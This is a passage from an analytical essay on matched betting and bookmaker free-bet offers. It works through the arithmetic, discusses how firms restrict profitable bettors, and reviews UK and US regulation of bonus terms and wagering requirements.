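Whelan then checked whether real odds behave this way, using the odds on 6,259 professional tennis matches between February 2021 and November 2025. The odds were recorded about half an hour before play at FanDuel and DraftKings, the two most popular American bookmakers. Tennis has no draws, and players with a one-in-five chance of winning are common. In each match, a customer could place the free bet on either player at either firm and hedge at the other, which makes four positions per match and 25,036 in all.

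The average margin was 4.5%. The guaranteed profits did peak for free bets with about a 21% chance of winning, and above that chance they followed the theory closely. Around a fifth of positions guaranteed more than 58 cents per free dollar, so a bettor would not have had to search long for one.

Profits on longer shots fell off less steeply than the formula predicts. The formula assumes the same margin on both players, but Whelan and Hegarty (2025) report in *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets* that in many markets bookmakers take a bigger margin on long shots than on favourites. Someone who uses a free bet on a long shot hedges by backing the favourite, and these large hedges cost less because the odds on strong favourites were a little better than the formula assumes.

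The rule of thumb does not seem to depend on a particular country or pricing model. Whelan repeated the analysis using odds from the British bookmakers Ladbrokes and Paddy Power on about 7,000 matches. The average margin was 5.8%, the formula gave a best chance of about 23%, and the data differed from the formula in the same way as before. Whelan also compares the result with an earlier calculation by the mathematician Edward Aboufadel, who assumed that underdogs carry the larger margin and got 18%.

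These quoted odds show that the prices were offered, but not that anyone earned 61 cents on the dollar. To earn that, a bettor would have to place both bets before either price moved, in amounts that both firms accepted.

### A full cycle, and who pays for it

Many bookmakers award a free bet only after the customer places a bet with their own money. Suppose a bookmaker offers a $50 free bet for a $50 qualifying bet, and every bookmaker's margin is 4.5%.

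The customer first bets $50 on one of two evenly matched players at the firm with the offer, and $50 on the other player at a second firm. The winning bet returns $95.50, so the customer loses $4.50 whoever wins. The customer then uses the free bet on a player with a 20.7% chance of winning, and bets about $150 on the opponent at the second firm. If the underdog wins, the free bet pays about $180.65 and the other bet loses $150; if the favourite wins, the free bet pays nothing and the other bet makes about $30.65. The customer therefore gains about $30.65 either way, which leaves a profit of about $26 after the $4.50 loss.

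A careful bettor can do slightly better by placing the qualifying bet on a favourite. Hedged, it costs m/p per dollar, so it is cheapest on favourites, whereas free bets are best used on outsiders. Under a rule like the one Caesars used, which excluded odds shorter than −300, the best qualifying bet would cost $3.14 instead of $4.50. Free bets from two firms are worth less if the customer uses them against each other. Two $50 free bets on opposite sides of an even match guarantee $45.50 in total, while hedging each separately with real money guarantees about $61.30.

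The $26 comes from the firm that made the offer. On average, that firm earns $2.25 from the qualifying bet and gives away $37.40 through the free bet, so it loses $35.15. The second firm earns $2.25 from the first hedge and $6.75 from the second, for a total of $9. It collects about a quarter of what its rival spends on the promotion and has little reason to turn the customer away.

Neither firm has seen anything unusual. The first has a new customer who bet on an even match and then on an underdog, while the second has someone who made an ordinary bet and then backed a favourite. A bettor who placed both sides with the same firm would be easy to spot, and Whelan warns that bookmakers treat this as abuse of a promotion and may ban the customer and cancel any remaining free bets. But a rule about what customers do at one firm doesn't cover a position split between two. Each firm has to infer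 the other side of the position from the side it can see, and many firms do restrict customers whose bets look suspicious.

Sources differ on whether matched betting breaks the rules. Anschell's guide for American bettors called covering both sides at different firms always acceptable. Newall, Cortis and Torrance (2025), in *Financial inducements in gambling marketing*, write that matched betting is legal but violates most operators' terms. Both may be right about the offers they had in mind. But a firm can't normally see anyone breaking such a term, so the term mainly gives it a reason to act once it suspects a customer.

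A firm can reduce the sure profit from a free bet by choosing the outcome itself, but this does not remove the profit. In September 2006, the online casino Mansion let customers bet $1,100 on the Pittsburgh Steelers against Miami, with the bookmakers' usual adjustment for the difference in skill between the teams. According to Newall and colleagues, customers would win $1,000 if the bet succeeded, get their full stake back if it failed, and could withdraw the money without conditions. This was in effect a free bet that paid winnings only, at close to even chances. A customer who also staked about $524 on Miami elsewhere, at odds of 1.91, would have been sure of about $476. That is 43 cents per dollar, compared with 61 for someone free to pick an underdog, but still a lot of money for two bets. The Steelers won, and Mansion paid its customers $5 million in profit.

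Restricting the odds would eliminate the gain from the $50 offer only if the firm limited the free bet to favourites at odds of about 1.10 or shorter. A winning free bet would then pay about $5, and few people would open an account for that.

The firm could instead require more qualifying bets. Each dollar staked at evens costs a matched bettor nine cents, because they pay the margin to both firms, so a requirement of about $340 would cancel the $30.65 profit. An unhedged customer pays the margin only once, or about $15 in total. This repair therefore costs the hedger more than anyone else, which few repairs do. But an unhedged bettor who meets the requirement and puts the free bet on the same underdog still expects to make about $22. The requirement removes the certain profit but leaves most of the average profit for people who can tolerate the risk. Theorists who study AI rewards have a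 related idea, the profitable loop, and a condition that rules it out for one kind of added reward, but in matched betting no single firm controls all the payments.

### Is it risk-free?

The hedge removes the risk of losing money if the match goes the wrong way. Sellers of matched-betting advice have tended to describe the activity as though that were the only risk. In September 2017, OddsMonkey, a service that directs members to free bets and teaches them to place the opposing bet, published "Ben's Matched Betting Diary", with what it presented as daily profits. Lewis Silkin's *Not such a safe bet* reports that the advertising regulator ruled against the company over the diary but accepted that the system works in theory.

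Some of the remaining risks come from the firms. Banks's forum members discussed bookmakers that withheld winnings or disappeared with deposits. They used the term "busting out" for losing the bet at the bookmaker and winning the one at the exchange, where their money was safer. They preferred this outcome even though the hedged profit was supposed to be the same either way.

Two firms can also settle the same match differently. An undated forum post by anksta, *I'm sick of emailin 20+ members so here it is......MATCHED BETTING*, warns that Betfair cancelled all bets if a tennis player retired injured in the first set, whereas other bookmakers cancelled them only if the match had never started. The post is weak evidence of any firm's present rules. In the example above, if the firm with the free bet cancelled it and the other firm did not, a retirement by the favourite could cost the customer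 the whole $150 hedge.

The best evidence on what happens to people who try matched betting comes from *There is no risk, so long as you follow the rules* (Bush-Evans, England and colleagues, 2026). In February 2025 the researchers surveyed 7,041 British gamblers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They invited those who said they currently did matched betting to a second survey, which 2,112 adults completed for £2.10 each. Respondents who did not regard matched betting as gambling had to explain why. Those who had run into difficulties described them, and those who had lost money gave the amount and the reason. The researchers read the 2,954 written answers, most of them about a sentence long, and grouped them into themes with help from a language model.

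Nearly 93% of respondents used calculators, subscription services or similar tools, yet 50.76% had lost money at some point. They mostly blamed mistakes, such as misreading the terms of an offer or getting the stakes wrong. One had laid £10 instead of £1, and another reported losing about £50 while learning. The largest loss quoted is £2,750, which the respondent blamed on being "stupid, plain and simple". Such errors are expensive relative to the gains. A bettor who accidentally puts the $150 hedge on the same underdog as the free bet will probably lose it all, and would need about six more $50 offers to recover.

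About 52% reported difficulties, most often that a bookmaker had restricted or closed their account. Others mentioned cancelled bets, websites that failed at the wrong moment, and firms that rejected their identity documents and would not release winnings.

Bush-Evans and colleagues interpret many of the answers as showing an illusion of control, since respondents treated each loss as a correctable error and still believed the method was safe. This is only partly convincing, because a wrong stake is a correctable error and the arithmetic is sound for someone who never makes one. The illusion is the expectation of making no errors over dozens of offers with changing terms.

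The 50.76% is the share of matched bettors who said they had ever lost money, and the paper doesn't report how many were ahead overall. Someone might have answered yes after losing £2 on a qualifying bet, though a small loss at that stage is expected. Some respondents may also not have been doing matched betting as the researchers define it. The 2,112 make up 30% of the gamblers in the first survey, which is surprisingly many for a method that needs several accounts and a calculator. One of them described "the feeling of maybe I will win", although hedging a bet is meant to remove that uncertainty.

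The sample also included only gamblers who used a paid survey site and were still matched betting, so it missed people who had quit after a bad loss or after bookmakers had restricted all their accounts. On a standard questionnaire, 14.2% scored in the range for problem gambling. Respondents who considered matched betting a form of gambling averaged 4.16 on the same questionnaire, against 1.36 for those who didn't. A single survey can't show whether matched betting had caused anyone's problems, or whether people with problems were more inclined to try it or more willing to call it gambling.

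A few answers do describe what bookmakers hope will happen when they give away free bets. One man had started taking the money he was making from matched betting "and using it to gamble normally", which he now thought was very stupid.

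## Restricting the bettor instead of the offer, 2000s to 2026

A bookmaker that wants more customers like him can try to identify the people who take its free bets purely for profit and restrict their accounts, instead of making the offer less generous for everyone.

The usual restriction is a lower stake factor, the share of the normal maximum bet that the firm will accept from a customer. If most customers can stake £500 on a match, someone with a stake factor of 1% can stake £5. Firms also exclude customers from promotions, refuse their bets on certain sports or close their accounts. Identity checks support all these measures by making it harder for restricted customers to register again and claim another welcome offer.

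A higher wagering requirement affects everyone who takes the bonus, while a restriction affects only the customers the firm picks out. The firm can restrict a customer on suspicion alone, without proving that they covered a bet elsewhere.

### Two kinds of bookmaker

Some bookmakers restrict hardly anyone. *New entry, strategic diversity and efficiency in soccer betting markets* (Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, 2018) divides football bookmakers into position-takers and book-balancers. Position-takers, such as Ladbrokes and William Hill, seldom change their odds, and they restrict customers who seem well informed. Book-balancers, such as Pinnacle and SBOBet, keep adjusting their odds so that they earn about the same whatever the result. Pinnacle told customers that it did not limit winners, because their bets helped it correct its odds, and that its traders could "focus on managing odds,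 not players".

Grant and colleagues compared SBOBet's odds with Ladbrokes' at nine points in the 24 hours before kick-off, for 2,132 matches in six major European leagues in 2012–13. SBOBet's odds had changed since the previous check 77% of the time, and Ladbrokes' 12.4% of the time.

When one firm moves its odds and another doesn't, a customer can sometimes make a guaranteed profit without any bonus. Suppose a position-taker offers 2.10 on one side of a two-way bet and a book-balancer offers 1.96 on the other. A customer who stakes £482.76 with the first and £517.24 with the second gets back about £1,013.80 either way, a profit of 1.38%. This is called arbitrage, and it works like matched betting, with a generous price in place of the free bet.

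Grant and colleagues looked for such combinations in odds from the last two hours before kick-off. Their program ignored any bookmaker whose website took more than 30 seconds to respond, so the prices were available together. They then calculated whether any set of stakes would pay the same profit on a home win, a draw and an away win. About a quarter of the matches (545) offered such a profit, which averaged 1.38%.

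In most markets, traders would close these gaps by taking the high price until the firm lowered it. Grant and colleagues argue that position-takers keep the price and turn the traders away. If the position-taker in the example accepts only £5 from this customer, the certain profit is 14p.

The gaps fit this explanation. In 84% of them, one kind of bookmaker offered the best odds on the favourite and the other kind offered the best odds on the outsider. But the researchers did not try to place the bets. Their evidence that position-takers restrict customers comes from firms' emails, press reports and a survey of racing bettors. Nearly half the opportunities also disappeared when the researchers left out one firm with unusual odds, Stan James.

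A position-taker may leave a price too high because it is slow to adjust it, or because the price serves as advertising. Position-takers had the best odds on the favourite in 58% of the arbitrage matches, and most of the public likes to back favourites. A price that advertises is in effect a small bonus, and restricting bettors limits what it costs the position-taker.

The researchers also simulated which firms would have paid for the profits. A customer who staked less at longer odds would have gained 4 cents per dollar bet with position-takers and lost 4.7 cents per dollar bet with book-balancers, close to the book-balancers' usual margin. Book-balancers therefore had no more reason to object to this customer than the second firm in the $50 free-bet example had to object to a matched bettor.

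### Choosing whom to restrict

A firm that restricted everyone who was winning would mostly restrict people who were just lucky. Suppose customers bet at odds of 1.90. An ordinary customer wins half the time and loses 5% of the money staked on average. A skilled one wins 54.2% of the time and makes 3%. (In *Betting restrictions and online wagering in Australia*, a study by Podesta and Thomas for the federal government, experienced bettors reported margins of 3–4%.) After 100 equal bets, the skilled customer has about a 63% chance of being ahead, and the ordinary customer has a 31% chance. If one customer in 50 is skilled, about 24 ordinary customers will be ahead for every skilled one.

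How a customer bets is more informative. Closing line value compares the odds a customer took with the final odds before the event. Someone who regularly gets 2.10 on teams that close at 1.95 is finding odds that were too high, even if those teams lose.

The state regulator in Massachusetts collected this measure from licensed firms. According to a memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have reduced limits, and customers who didn't were more likely to have raised ones. Few of the customers with reduced limits were VIPs, while VIPs were far more common among those with raised limits. The analysis considered no other reasons for a limit, though by the memo's own account there probably are some.

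Firms also look for people who bet like typical customers. An interviewee from the bookmaker BetStars told Geegeez, a racing website, that recreational customers stake around the average amount and mix single bets with multiples. BetStars was new and had attracted skilled bettors first, and it had restricted about 6% of its customers that year.

These signs are unreliable, but a firm can still profit from acting on them. Suppose a matched bettor would take ten more of the $50 offers in a year, each costing the firm about $35, and an ordinary customer is worth $100 a year (an invented figure). Closing the matched bettor's account saves the firm $350, while closing an ordinary customer's account by mistake loses it $100. The firm therefore gains on average by closing any account with more than about a 22% chance of belonging to a matched bettor. It could make money even if three in four of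 the accounts it closed belonged to ordinary customers, because the harm to those customers doesn't reduce its profits.

### How many accounts firms restrict

The largest set of figures is from Britain, where the Gambling Commission requested a year's data from some of the biggest online betting firms. In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (2025), Rhodes, the Commission's chief executive, reported that the firms had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons.

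| | Britain | Massachusetts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts with a reduced stake limit | 2.68% | 0.64% |
| Accounts closed for commercial reasons | 2.23% | no figure |
| Of the reduced limits, those below 1% of the normal maximum | 22% | 13% |
| Of the reduced limits, those at half the normal maximum or more | 14% | 18% |

The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. The Massachusetts regulator asked firms how many customers had registered, so its total may include dormant accounts. Both regulators counted accounts, so a person restricted at several firms is counted more than once. In both places, restrictions usually cut betting limits drastically. In Britain, nearly 60% of reduced limits were below a tenth of the normal maximum.

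In the British data, 46.78% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetimes, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. If those percentages apply to the whole sample, the firms had restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones, which means they were more than twice as likely to restrict a winner but left most winners unrestricted.

About half of the restricted accounts had lost money. Some probably belonged to ordinary customers whom the firms had misjudged. Others may have belonged to skilled bettors on a bad run, or to matched bettors who had lost at the bookmaker and won on an exchange. The figures do not separate these groups or show how many restrictions were a response to bonus play.

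Sportsbooks that misjudged a customer did not reliably correct the mistake. When the Massachusetts regulator collected data on the same accounts again after six months, most stake factors had not changed, even where the customer's closing line value had changed substantially.

Other estimates are rougher. Grant and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of British racing bettors that was used to estimate that 20,000 accounts had been closed in six months. Rhodes's percentages work out to about 333,000 commercial closures among a year's active accounts, so either closures had become much more common or the earlier estimate was far too low. In Australia, bettors and industry representatives told Podesta and Thomas that closures probably affected under 1% of accounts, or about 10,000, including those closed for fraud. InGame, an American trade site, reports that BetMGM said limits affected about 1% of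 its Massachusetts accounts. It also reports that Wyoming's regulator found that firms had restricted fewer than 1% of customers there and concluded that the problem was not widespread.

### Disguise and new customers

Banks studied 1,791 forum discussion threads and took part in the betting without telling the members that they were being studied. The members knew that firms were watching for customers who profited at the firms' expense, and they called a restriction a "gubbing". To avoid one, they tried to pass as "mug punters", ordinary customers expected to lose, and some made extra bets as "cover play". One said that accepting a small loss could lead to future bonuses if the firm thought it could profit from the bettor.

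A restriction could also stop a customer from finishing a wagering requirement and withdrawing the money. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Free bets and account restrictions in relation to sports betting* now requires firms to let customers who have started qualifying for a free bet get it.

Bettors who disguise their matched betting with ordinary bets lose money on those bets. The matched bettor in the earlier example makes about $26 from each $50 offer. If they also place $200 of ordinary bets at a 4.5% margin, they lose $9 on average, and the firm recovers that much of the $35 it lost on the offer. About $580 of such bets would use up the whole profit. The threat of a restriction can therefore make an exploit less profitable even when the firm never identifies the person using it.

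But the disguise also makes the firm's evidence less reliable. A firm can't observe why someone opened an account, so it relies on a proxy such as their pattern of bets. Once bettors know roughly what the firm is looking for, some of the customers who seem most ordinary are imitating ordinary customers, and the firm most easily catches those who never thought to hide anything.

Restrictions also do little to stop customers from exploiting their first offer, because the firm has no betting history to judge. A thousand matched bettors who each take one $50 offer cost the firm about $35,000, even if it closes every account the next day. Restrictions limit how long each bettor can profit from one firm, but new customers who have read a guide can still exploit the offer.

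A bettor eventually runs out of firms. Some then open accounts in other people's names, which turns lawful play into something closer to fraud. Rhodes gave this as one reason the Commission was interested in restrictions. Another was that restrictions might push customers towards illegal operators. Of the 17 bettors in the Australian study, 16 had an account with an illegal offshore operator, mainly because they couldn't bet as much as they wanted at home. Most of the 17 considered themselves astute or professional gamblers, and some had complained to the government about restrictions, so this share can't be applied to restricted customers in general.

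### The dispute over restrictions

Operators argue that nobody has a right to bet with them. The law firm Wiggin's *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* defends restrictions as a legitimate commercial decision, and Rhodes agrees that discrimination law does not treat being a successful bettor as a protected characteristic. Australian operators told Podesta and Thomas that gambling should be for recreation and not a source of income. They were also concerned that customers want odds on more and more events, including obscure ones that few people bet on, and that a firm can't price them all accurately. Someone with better or inside information could take a lot of money before the firm noticed its mistake. According to Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks*, a regulatory official in the state said that limits also helped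 to protect the integrity of sporting events.

Restricted bettors object that firms advertise prices to everyone and then refuse bets from the people most likely to profit from them, while encouraging losing customers to bet more. Grant and colleagues quote a 2016 Guardian report about a woman who was taking legal action against Bet365 over an unpaid balance of £54,000. After she lost £23,000 on horse races in a day, the firm raised her maximum bet. The next day she won £47,000, and it cut her maximum on racing to £1. It still let her bet as much as she liked on gaming products, where its margin was guaranteed. One customer's dispute can't establish how firms usually behave, but the Massachusetts data show the same tendency to raise limits for losers and lower them for winners. In October 2026, CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* described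 extravagant perks for customers who were losing large sums.

Both sides can argue that their position helps ordinary customers. A firm that can exclude skilled bettors may be able to afford better promotions for everyone else, but some of the Australian bettors and one small operator argued that skilled bettors improve the odds on popular teams by backing their opponents. There is no reliable estimate of either effect.

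The bettors have a stronger case on disclosure. Podesta and Thomas checked the terms of 20 Australian operators. All 20 reserved the right to restrict or close accounts, but usually in a long legal document behind a small link. One showed its terms only to people who had already signed up. Even if a firm is entitled to refuse a customer's next bet, it should disclose that possibility before the customer deposits money. Explaining each decision is harder, because precise reasons would help bettors disguise themselves. Wiggin expects British operators to resist any requirement to give reasons.

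Massachusetts commissioners voted in December 2025 to draw up disclosure rules, which the Daily Hampshire Gazette described as a first for a US state. According to Covers, the resulting rule requires firms to notify a customer of a new limit within 48 hours and to give a specific explanation instead of boilerplate. Firms had to comply by June 1, 2026, though they could ask for more time. InGame reports that they must also notify customers whom they limited years earlier. Firms can still set whatever limits they like.

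Racing authorities in New South Wales and Victoria went further and adopted minimum-bet rules, which require a bookmaker to accept bets on which it could lose up to a set amount. If that amount were $1,000, the bookmaker would have to accept a stake of $250 at odds of 5.0, or $2,000 at odds of 1.5. It may not close or restrict an account to avoid the rule. A position-taker under such a rule has to correct its bad prices, accept the losses or charge everyone a larger margin.

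Podesta and Thomas suggested extending these rules to other sports across Australia, with minimums that vary by how much money each sport attracts, and evaluating the costs. The rules apply to bets at advertised odds, so they would not necessarily stop a firm from excluding a customer from free bets.

A consultant suggested that the Massachusetts regulator instead admit betting exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that welcome skilled customers, calling this the "best solution" (Dorson, 2025, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*). Restricted bettors would then be able to bet legally elsewhere, and existing firms would not have to change their offers or prices.

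New York's regulator is also trying to limit how firms choose who gets generous offers. Pearson (2026), in *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*, reports that rules proposed in October 2026 would bar firms from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers. This would make it harder for firms to reserve their best promotions for customers they expect to lose money.

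## British regulators limit the operators' repairs, 2016 to 2026

Every March, Cheltenham hosts one of Britain's biggest race meetings, and bookmakers compete for new customers with special offers. In 2016, TGP Europe and Fesuge, two companies in the same Isle of Man group, ran bonus offers for the meeting under four brand names. After reviewing who had claimed them, the companies suspended more than 5,000 accounts.

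Existing customers appeared to have opened extra accounts, some in different names, to claim the same bonus several times, although the terms allowed each customer only one account. But the companies relied on a much broader clause, quoted by CMS, that let them suspend or cancel the account of anyone they suspected of abusing a bonus, or who was "likely to benefit through such abuse". The clause did not define abuse, and the terms did not make clear that existing customers could not claim the new-customer bonus.

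Some genuine new customers lost their accounts along with people who were using several, according to SBC News' *Punters angry at TGP Holdings Cheltenham 2016 non payout* (2016). About 800 customers made more than 1,000 complaints to the Gambling Commission and the Independent Betting Adjudication Service, which rules on disputes between bettors and firms. Woods Whur's *Public statement issued by the Gambling Commission in relation to TGP Europe* reports that the companies settled most of the complaints that went to the adjudicators. In the few remaining cases, the adjudicators mostly found that the companies had acted reasonably. The companies may therefore have been right about many of the accounts they suspected, but a few unsettled disputes are a poor sample of 5,000 accounts.

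The companies refunded the stakes of everyone affected, whether their bets had won or lost. This benefited people whose bets had lost, but winners lost their winnings. Someone who had won a £20 bet at 10-1 was due £220, so a refund left them £200 short. A matched bettor who had covered that bet on an exchange would also have lost about £200 there.

In January 2017, the companies settled with the Commission. They accepted that their terms were unfair, agreed to define bonus abuse and improve their fraud checks, and paid £7,000 towards the cost of the investigation. They also admitted that their software had failed to detect multiple accounts at registration. If it had worked, they would have had much less need for a clause about abuse.

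### Why the regulators objected to the terms

By then the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, was investigating the whole online industry at the Commission's request. It heard from more than 1,000 customers and focused on casino bonuses.

The CMA's *Making the online gambling sector fairer* (2018) gives the example of a customer who deposits £20, gets a £20 bonus and has to stake at least £800 before withdrawing anything. On slots with a 4% house edge, a customer who stakes £800 loses £32 on average, so accepting the £20 bonus leaves them £12 worse off. Under many offers, customers who won with their own money before using the bonus could not withdraw those winnings either.

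Lusty, who led the investigation, argued that this was unfair. Once an operator accepts a bet, it owes the customer any winnings as a debt. The operator could keep a losing stake immediately, while a winner had to go on gambling to get paid. Explaining the terms clearly could not solve this, because customers deciding whether to take the bonus would have to weigh it against winnings they did not have yet. Lusty also thought that people tend to overvalue extra funds, and that the terms stopped customers from quitting when they wanted to.

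In February 2018, Ladbrokes, William Hill and PT Entertainment gave the CMA formal commitments, known as undertakings, and BGO Entertainment soon did the same. They agreed to show each customer's deposit and bonus as separate balances, and to let customers withdraw the deposit balance at any time. Winnings go to whichever balance funded the bet. When a bet uses both, the operator divides the winnings in proportion (CMA, 2018). If a customer bets £6 of their own money and £4 of bonus money and the bet returns £50, they can withdraw £30 at once, and the other £20 stays subject to the wagering requirement.

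Separating the balances protected ordinary customers but had little effect on bettors who staked everything at once. A customer who fails to meet the requirement now loses only the bonus, as with the no-deposit bonuses of the 2000s. Suppose a casino gives a £100 bonus and requires the customer to stake 40 times that amount, or £4,000, on games with a 4% house edge. A bettor stakes the whole bonus on a 10% chance that returns 9.6 times the stake. If the bet wins, the bettor has £960, and staking the remaining £3,900 costs £156 on average. This leaves £804 one time in ten, so the bonus is worth about £80, close to what the same plan was worth when casinos mixed bonuses with deposits.

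Lusty also objected to rules about how customers played. Some operators banned "low risk betting strategies", or any behaviour that they considered an abuse of the offer. Betting on red and black together is clearly low risk, but playing blackjack at the minimum stake might or might not count, and the operator decided only after the customer had played.

A rule like this lets an operator see the result before deciding whether to apply it. The operator can keep a customer's £10 stake if the bet loses, but decide that the customer broke the rule and refuse to pay if it wins. An operator that did this consistently would never lose to a customer whose play was arguably low risk. The terms would have allowed this, though the CMA did not show that any operator had gone that far.

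This helps to explain why the CMA treated software-enforced limits differently. Under the undertakings, an operator can restrict how customers bet their own money only if its software blocks the forbidden bets. A customer loses no money when a bet is blocked, and the operator has to apply the rule before anyone knows whether the bet would have won. With bonus money, operators could still confiscate winnings afterwards, as long as they had stated the rule clearly in advance and explained the breach. In AI training, the corresponding choice is between making an action impossible in the environment and penalising it in the reward.

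The undertakings also covered free bets. Some firms had restricted customers partway through their qualifying bets, which reduced or cancelled the free bet they were working towards. Lusty called it inappropriate for a firm to change its side of the deal once a customer had acted on it. Firms therefore agreed to let such customers finish qualifying, and the Commission's guidance still requires this.

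Operators have some leeway to restrict qualifying bets. The CMA said that barring a customer from the most popular selections in a major football market would make qualifying materially harder, but barring only long shots probably would not. A ban on long shots would hardly affect matched bettors, since favourites are the cheapest choice for a hedged qualifying bet.

The operators did not admit breaking the law, and no court ruled on the terms. The law firm CMS questioned whether the Gambling Commission could confidently punish other companies for ignoring commitments they had never made. The Commission nevertheless told every licensed operator to comply, and strengthened its licence rules in October 2018. In a joint letter with the CMA in April 2019, the Commission said the adjudication service had recorded a significant reduction in disputes over bonuses and other promotions. The letter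 contains no figures, and the reduction could have come from clearer terms, less generous offers or both.

### Forbidding only what the terms list

The Commission later turned these principles into guidance for all operators, *Promotional play restrictions*. Under this guidance, an operator's terms must list every prohibited type or pattern of play. The operator may not reserve sole discretion to decide what counts as a breach, or punish a form of play it did not describe beforehand. If it withholds winnings, it must tell the customer which term they broke.

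This makes the operator responsible for anticipating exploits. Suppose a casino's terms prohibit betting on red and black together at roulette. A bettor can instead put £1 on each of 35 of the 37 numbers, which wins £1 about 95% of the time and loses £35 otherwise. The average loss is still 2.7% of the stake. The casino's rule does not cover this bet, though a broader rule against "low risk" betting might have.

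The casino can add the new method to its list, but only for customers who have not yet opted in to the promotion or made a deposit to get it. Under the undertakings, an operator may change the terms for existing participants only to prevent fraud or something similar, so a newly discovered method keeps working for everyone already in the promotion. An operator can limit the cost by running short promotions or starting with a few customers.

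Operators may still act against fraud and similar conduct, as long as they keep the terms covering it separate from the restrictions on play. But the guidance, like Lusty's speech, groups "exploitation of loopholes" with fraud, and those words could describe the roulette method above. The guidance also lists "bonus abuse" alongside fraud and cheating without defining it, although TGP and Fesuge had got into trouble for failing to define the same words.

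Vague terms persisted. In July 2025, more than seven years after the first undertakings, the Commission announced a £170,000 fine for Taichi Tech, which ran the site Fafabet. Its bonus terms for new casino promotions gave it the right "at their own discretion to close accounts or forfeit winnings", according to the Gambling Commission's *Taichi Tech Limited fined £170,000 for unfair terms and conditions* (2025). The case does not show how common such clauses were. Nor does it show how large a fine the clause alone would have brought, because the penalty also covered failures to prevent money laundering and to intervene when customers showed signs of harm. An article published by Chambers and Partners advises operators that having a defective term is a breach, even if they never use it.

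### Limiting the size of the requirement

The undertakings did not limit how many times a customer had to stake a bonus. The CMA considered a wagering requirement unlikely to be unfair if it applied only to bonus money, and some operators still required customers to stake a bonus up to 60 times.

After a government white paper on gambling reform in April 2023, the Commission consulted on banning wagering requirements or capping them at one, five or ten times the bonus. It received 74 written responses. Slightly more respondents favoured a cap than a ban, and in March 2025 the Commission chose a cap of ten times the bonus. The cap took effect on January 19, 2026.

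The Commission's main reason was harm to customers. *Gambling promotions to be safer and simpler* (2025) gives the example of a £10 bonus with a 50-times requirement, which means the customer has to place £500 of bets. The Commission thought such requirements could confuse people and lead them to gamble longer and faster than usual. Some respondents who supported a ban also argued that customers could not estimate what an offer was worth.

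Most of the industry strongly opposed a ban. Companies said that offers without a requirement would not be financially viable, because organised groups would use bots and stolen identities to collect the "free money" on a large scale. Some said that a cap below ten would have the same effect. They also warned that less generous offers would drive customers to illegal sites. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, repeated this concern in SoloAzar's *UK Gambling Commission confirms major online gambling reforms for 2026*.

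A customer who makes small bets at a 4% edge loses, on average, 40% of the bonus to the operator in meeting a ten-times requirement, by the formula used earlier for the value of a bonus. The table shows the average value of a £100 bonus at the wagering requirements in the consultation and at two higher ones. These values apply if only bonus money is at stake, every bet counts in full, and the operator doesn't limit bets or winnings.

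| Wagering requirement | Very small bets | The whole bonus on a 10% chance, then small bets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 times | £96 | £96 |
| 5 times | £80 | £94 |
| 10 times | £60 | £92 |
| 40 times | about £0 | £80 |
| 60 times | about £0 | £72 |

The cap on wagering requirements is worth a lot to cautious customers, for whom a bonus that had to be wagered 40 times was nearly worthless, but it makes little difference to bettors who gamble the whole bonus at once, because they were already avoiding most of the requirement.

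The same figures weaken the industry's argument about organised groups. A group with a thousand accounts can afford to lose on 900 of them, so it would use the method in the last column. Reducing the cap from ten to one would raise its average profit per account by less than £4. Limits on bets, games and winnings would reduce that profit far more than the requirement does. In Britain, customers can stake at most £5 per spin on online slots, so a bettor would already have to use another game or look for a machine that pays rare, large prizes.

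The Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* (2025) also found no clear evidence for the claims that a ban or a low cap would increase fraud or money laundering, and said that operators should catch organised groups by checking identities at registration. But the Commission thought operators were "highly likely" to respond to a ban or a cap of one or five by bringing in other terms to stop people from cashing out, and that these might be worse for customers.

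The Commission also reasoned that small operators might struggle to compete with large ones that could afford many generous offers, and that customers who wanted big bonuses might go to illegal sites. It saw little evidence that five was a better limit than ten. A limit of ten changed little for at least one operator, because 75% of its offers were already at or below that level.

The rule has a large gap, because the Commission did not limit game weighting. If a casino counts only 25p of each £1 staked on a slot, a ten-times requirement on a £100 bonus means £4,000 of bets. At a 4% edge, a player would lose £160 on average, the same as under a 40-times requirement with full weighting. Casinomeister's *UK Bonus Reforms*, a press release from a website that takes up players' complaints, warned that operators could undermine the cap in this way. The Commission had heard the same concern in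 its consultation and decided that it did not yet need to review the weighting rules. It said it could act, and consider banning wagering requirements, if operators changed their weights in ways that considerably affected customers.

### Separating betting offers from casino offers

The other rule that took effect in January 2026 stops operators from combining different products in one offer. The Commission recognises four products: betting, bingo, casino games and lotteries. Before the change, a bookmaker could give free spins on a slot machine to someone who bet £5 on football, in the hope that the customer would take up slots.

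*Socially responsible incentives* (Rajania, 2025) explains the Commission's test, which compares what the customer has to do with what they receive. "Bet £5 and get £10 free bet" is acceptable, but "Bet £5 to get 20 free spins" is not. An operator can't avoid the rule by offering a free daily game whose prizes include both bets and spins. It may send two separate offers in the same email if the customer has agreed to receive both kinds.

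The rules also make an exception for bonus money that customers can spend on any product. A matched bettor who receives £10 of credit for a £5 bet can use it on whichever product converts it to cash most cheaply, while a customer who likes slots will probably spend it on slots.

The Commission justified the ban by saying that mixed offers could confuse customers and by citing evidence that people who gamble on several products are at greater risk of harm. That evidence alone is a weak basis for the ban, since people who already gamble heavily may be more likely to try several products. Some respondents disputed that mixing products made offers harder to understand. The Commission re-examined its research methods and stood by them. CMS's *Gambling Commission introduces ban on mixed product promotional offers* (2025) reports industry criticism that the ban could hurt smaller operators most.

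The Commission had also wanted to require that no bonus lead to "excessive intensity" of gambling, but it dropped the rule after agreeing with operators that the term was hard to define. Like an operator trying to ban abuse, it could prohibit a wagering multiple above ten or free spins for a football bet, but it could not define the harm it wanted to prevent.

### What operators offered instead in 2026

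Operators facing a ten-times requirement can make bonuses smaller, rely more on other conditions, or drop the requirement. The evidence about which option they chose is poor, because most of it comes from websites with an interest in promoting offers.

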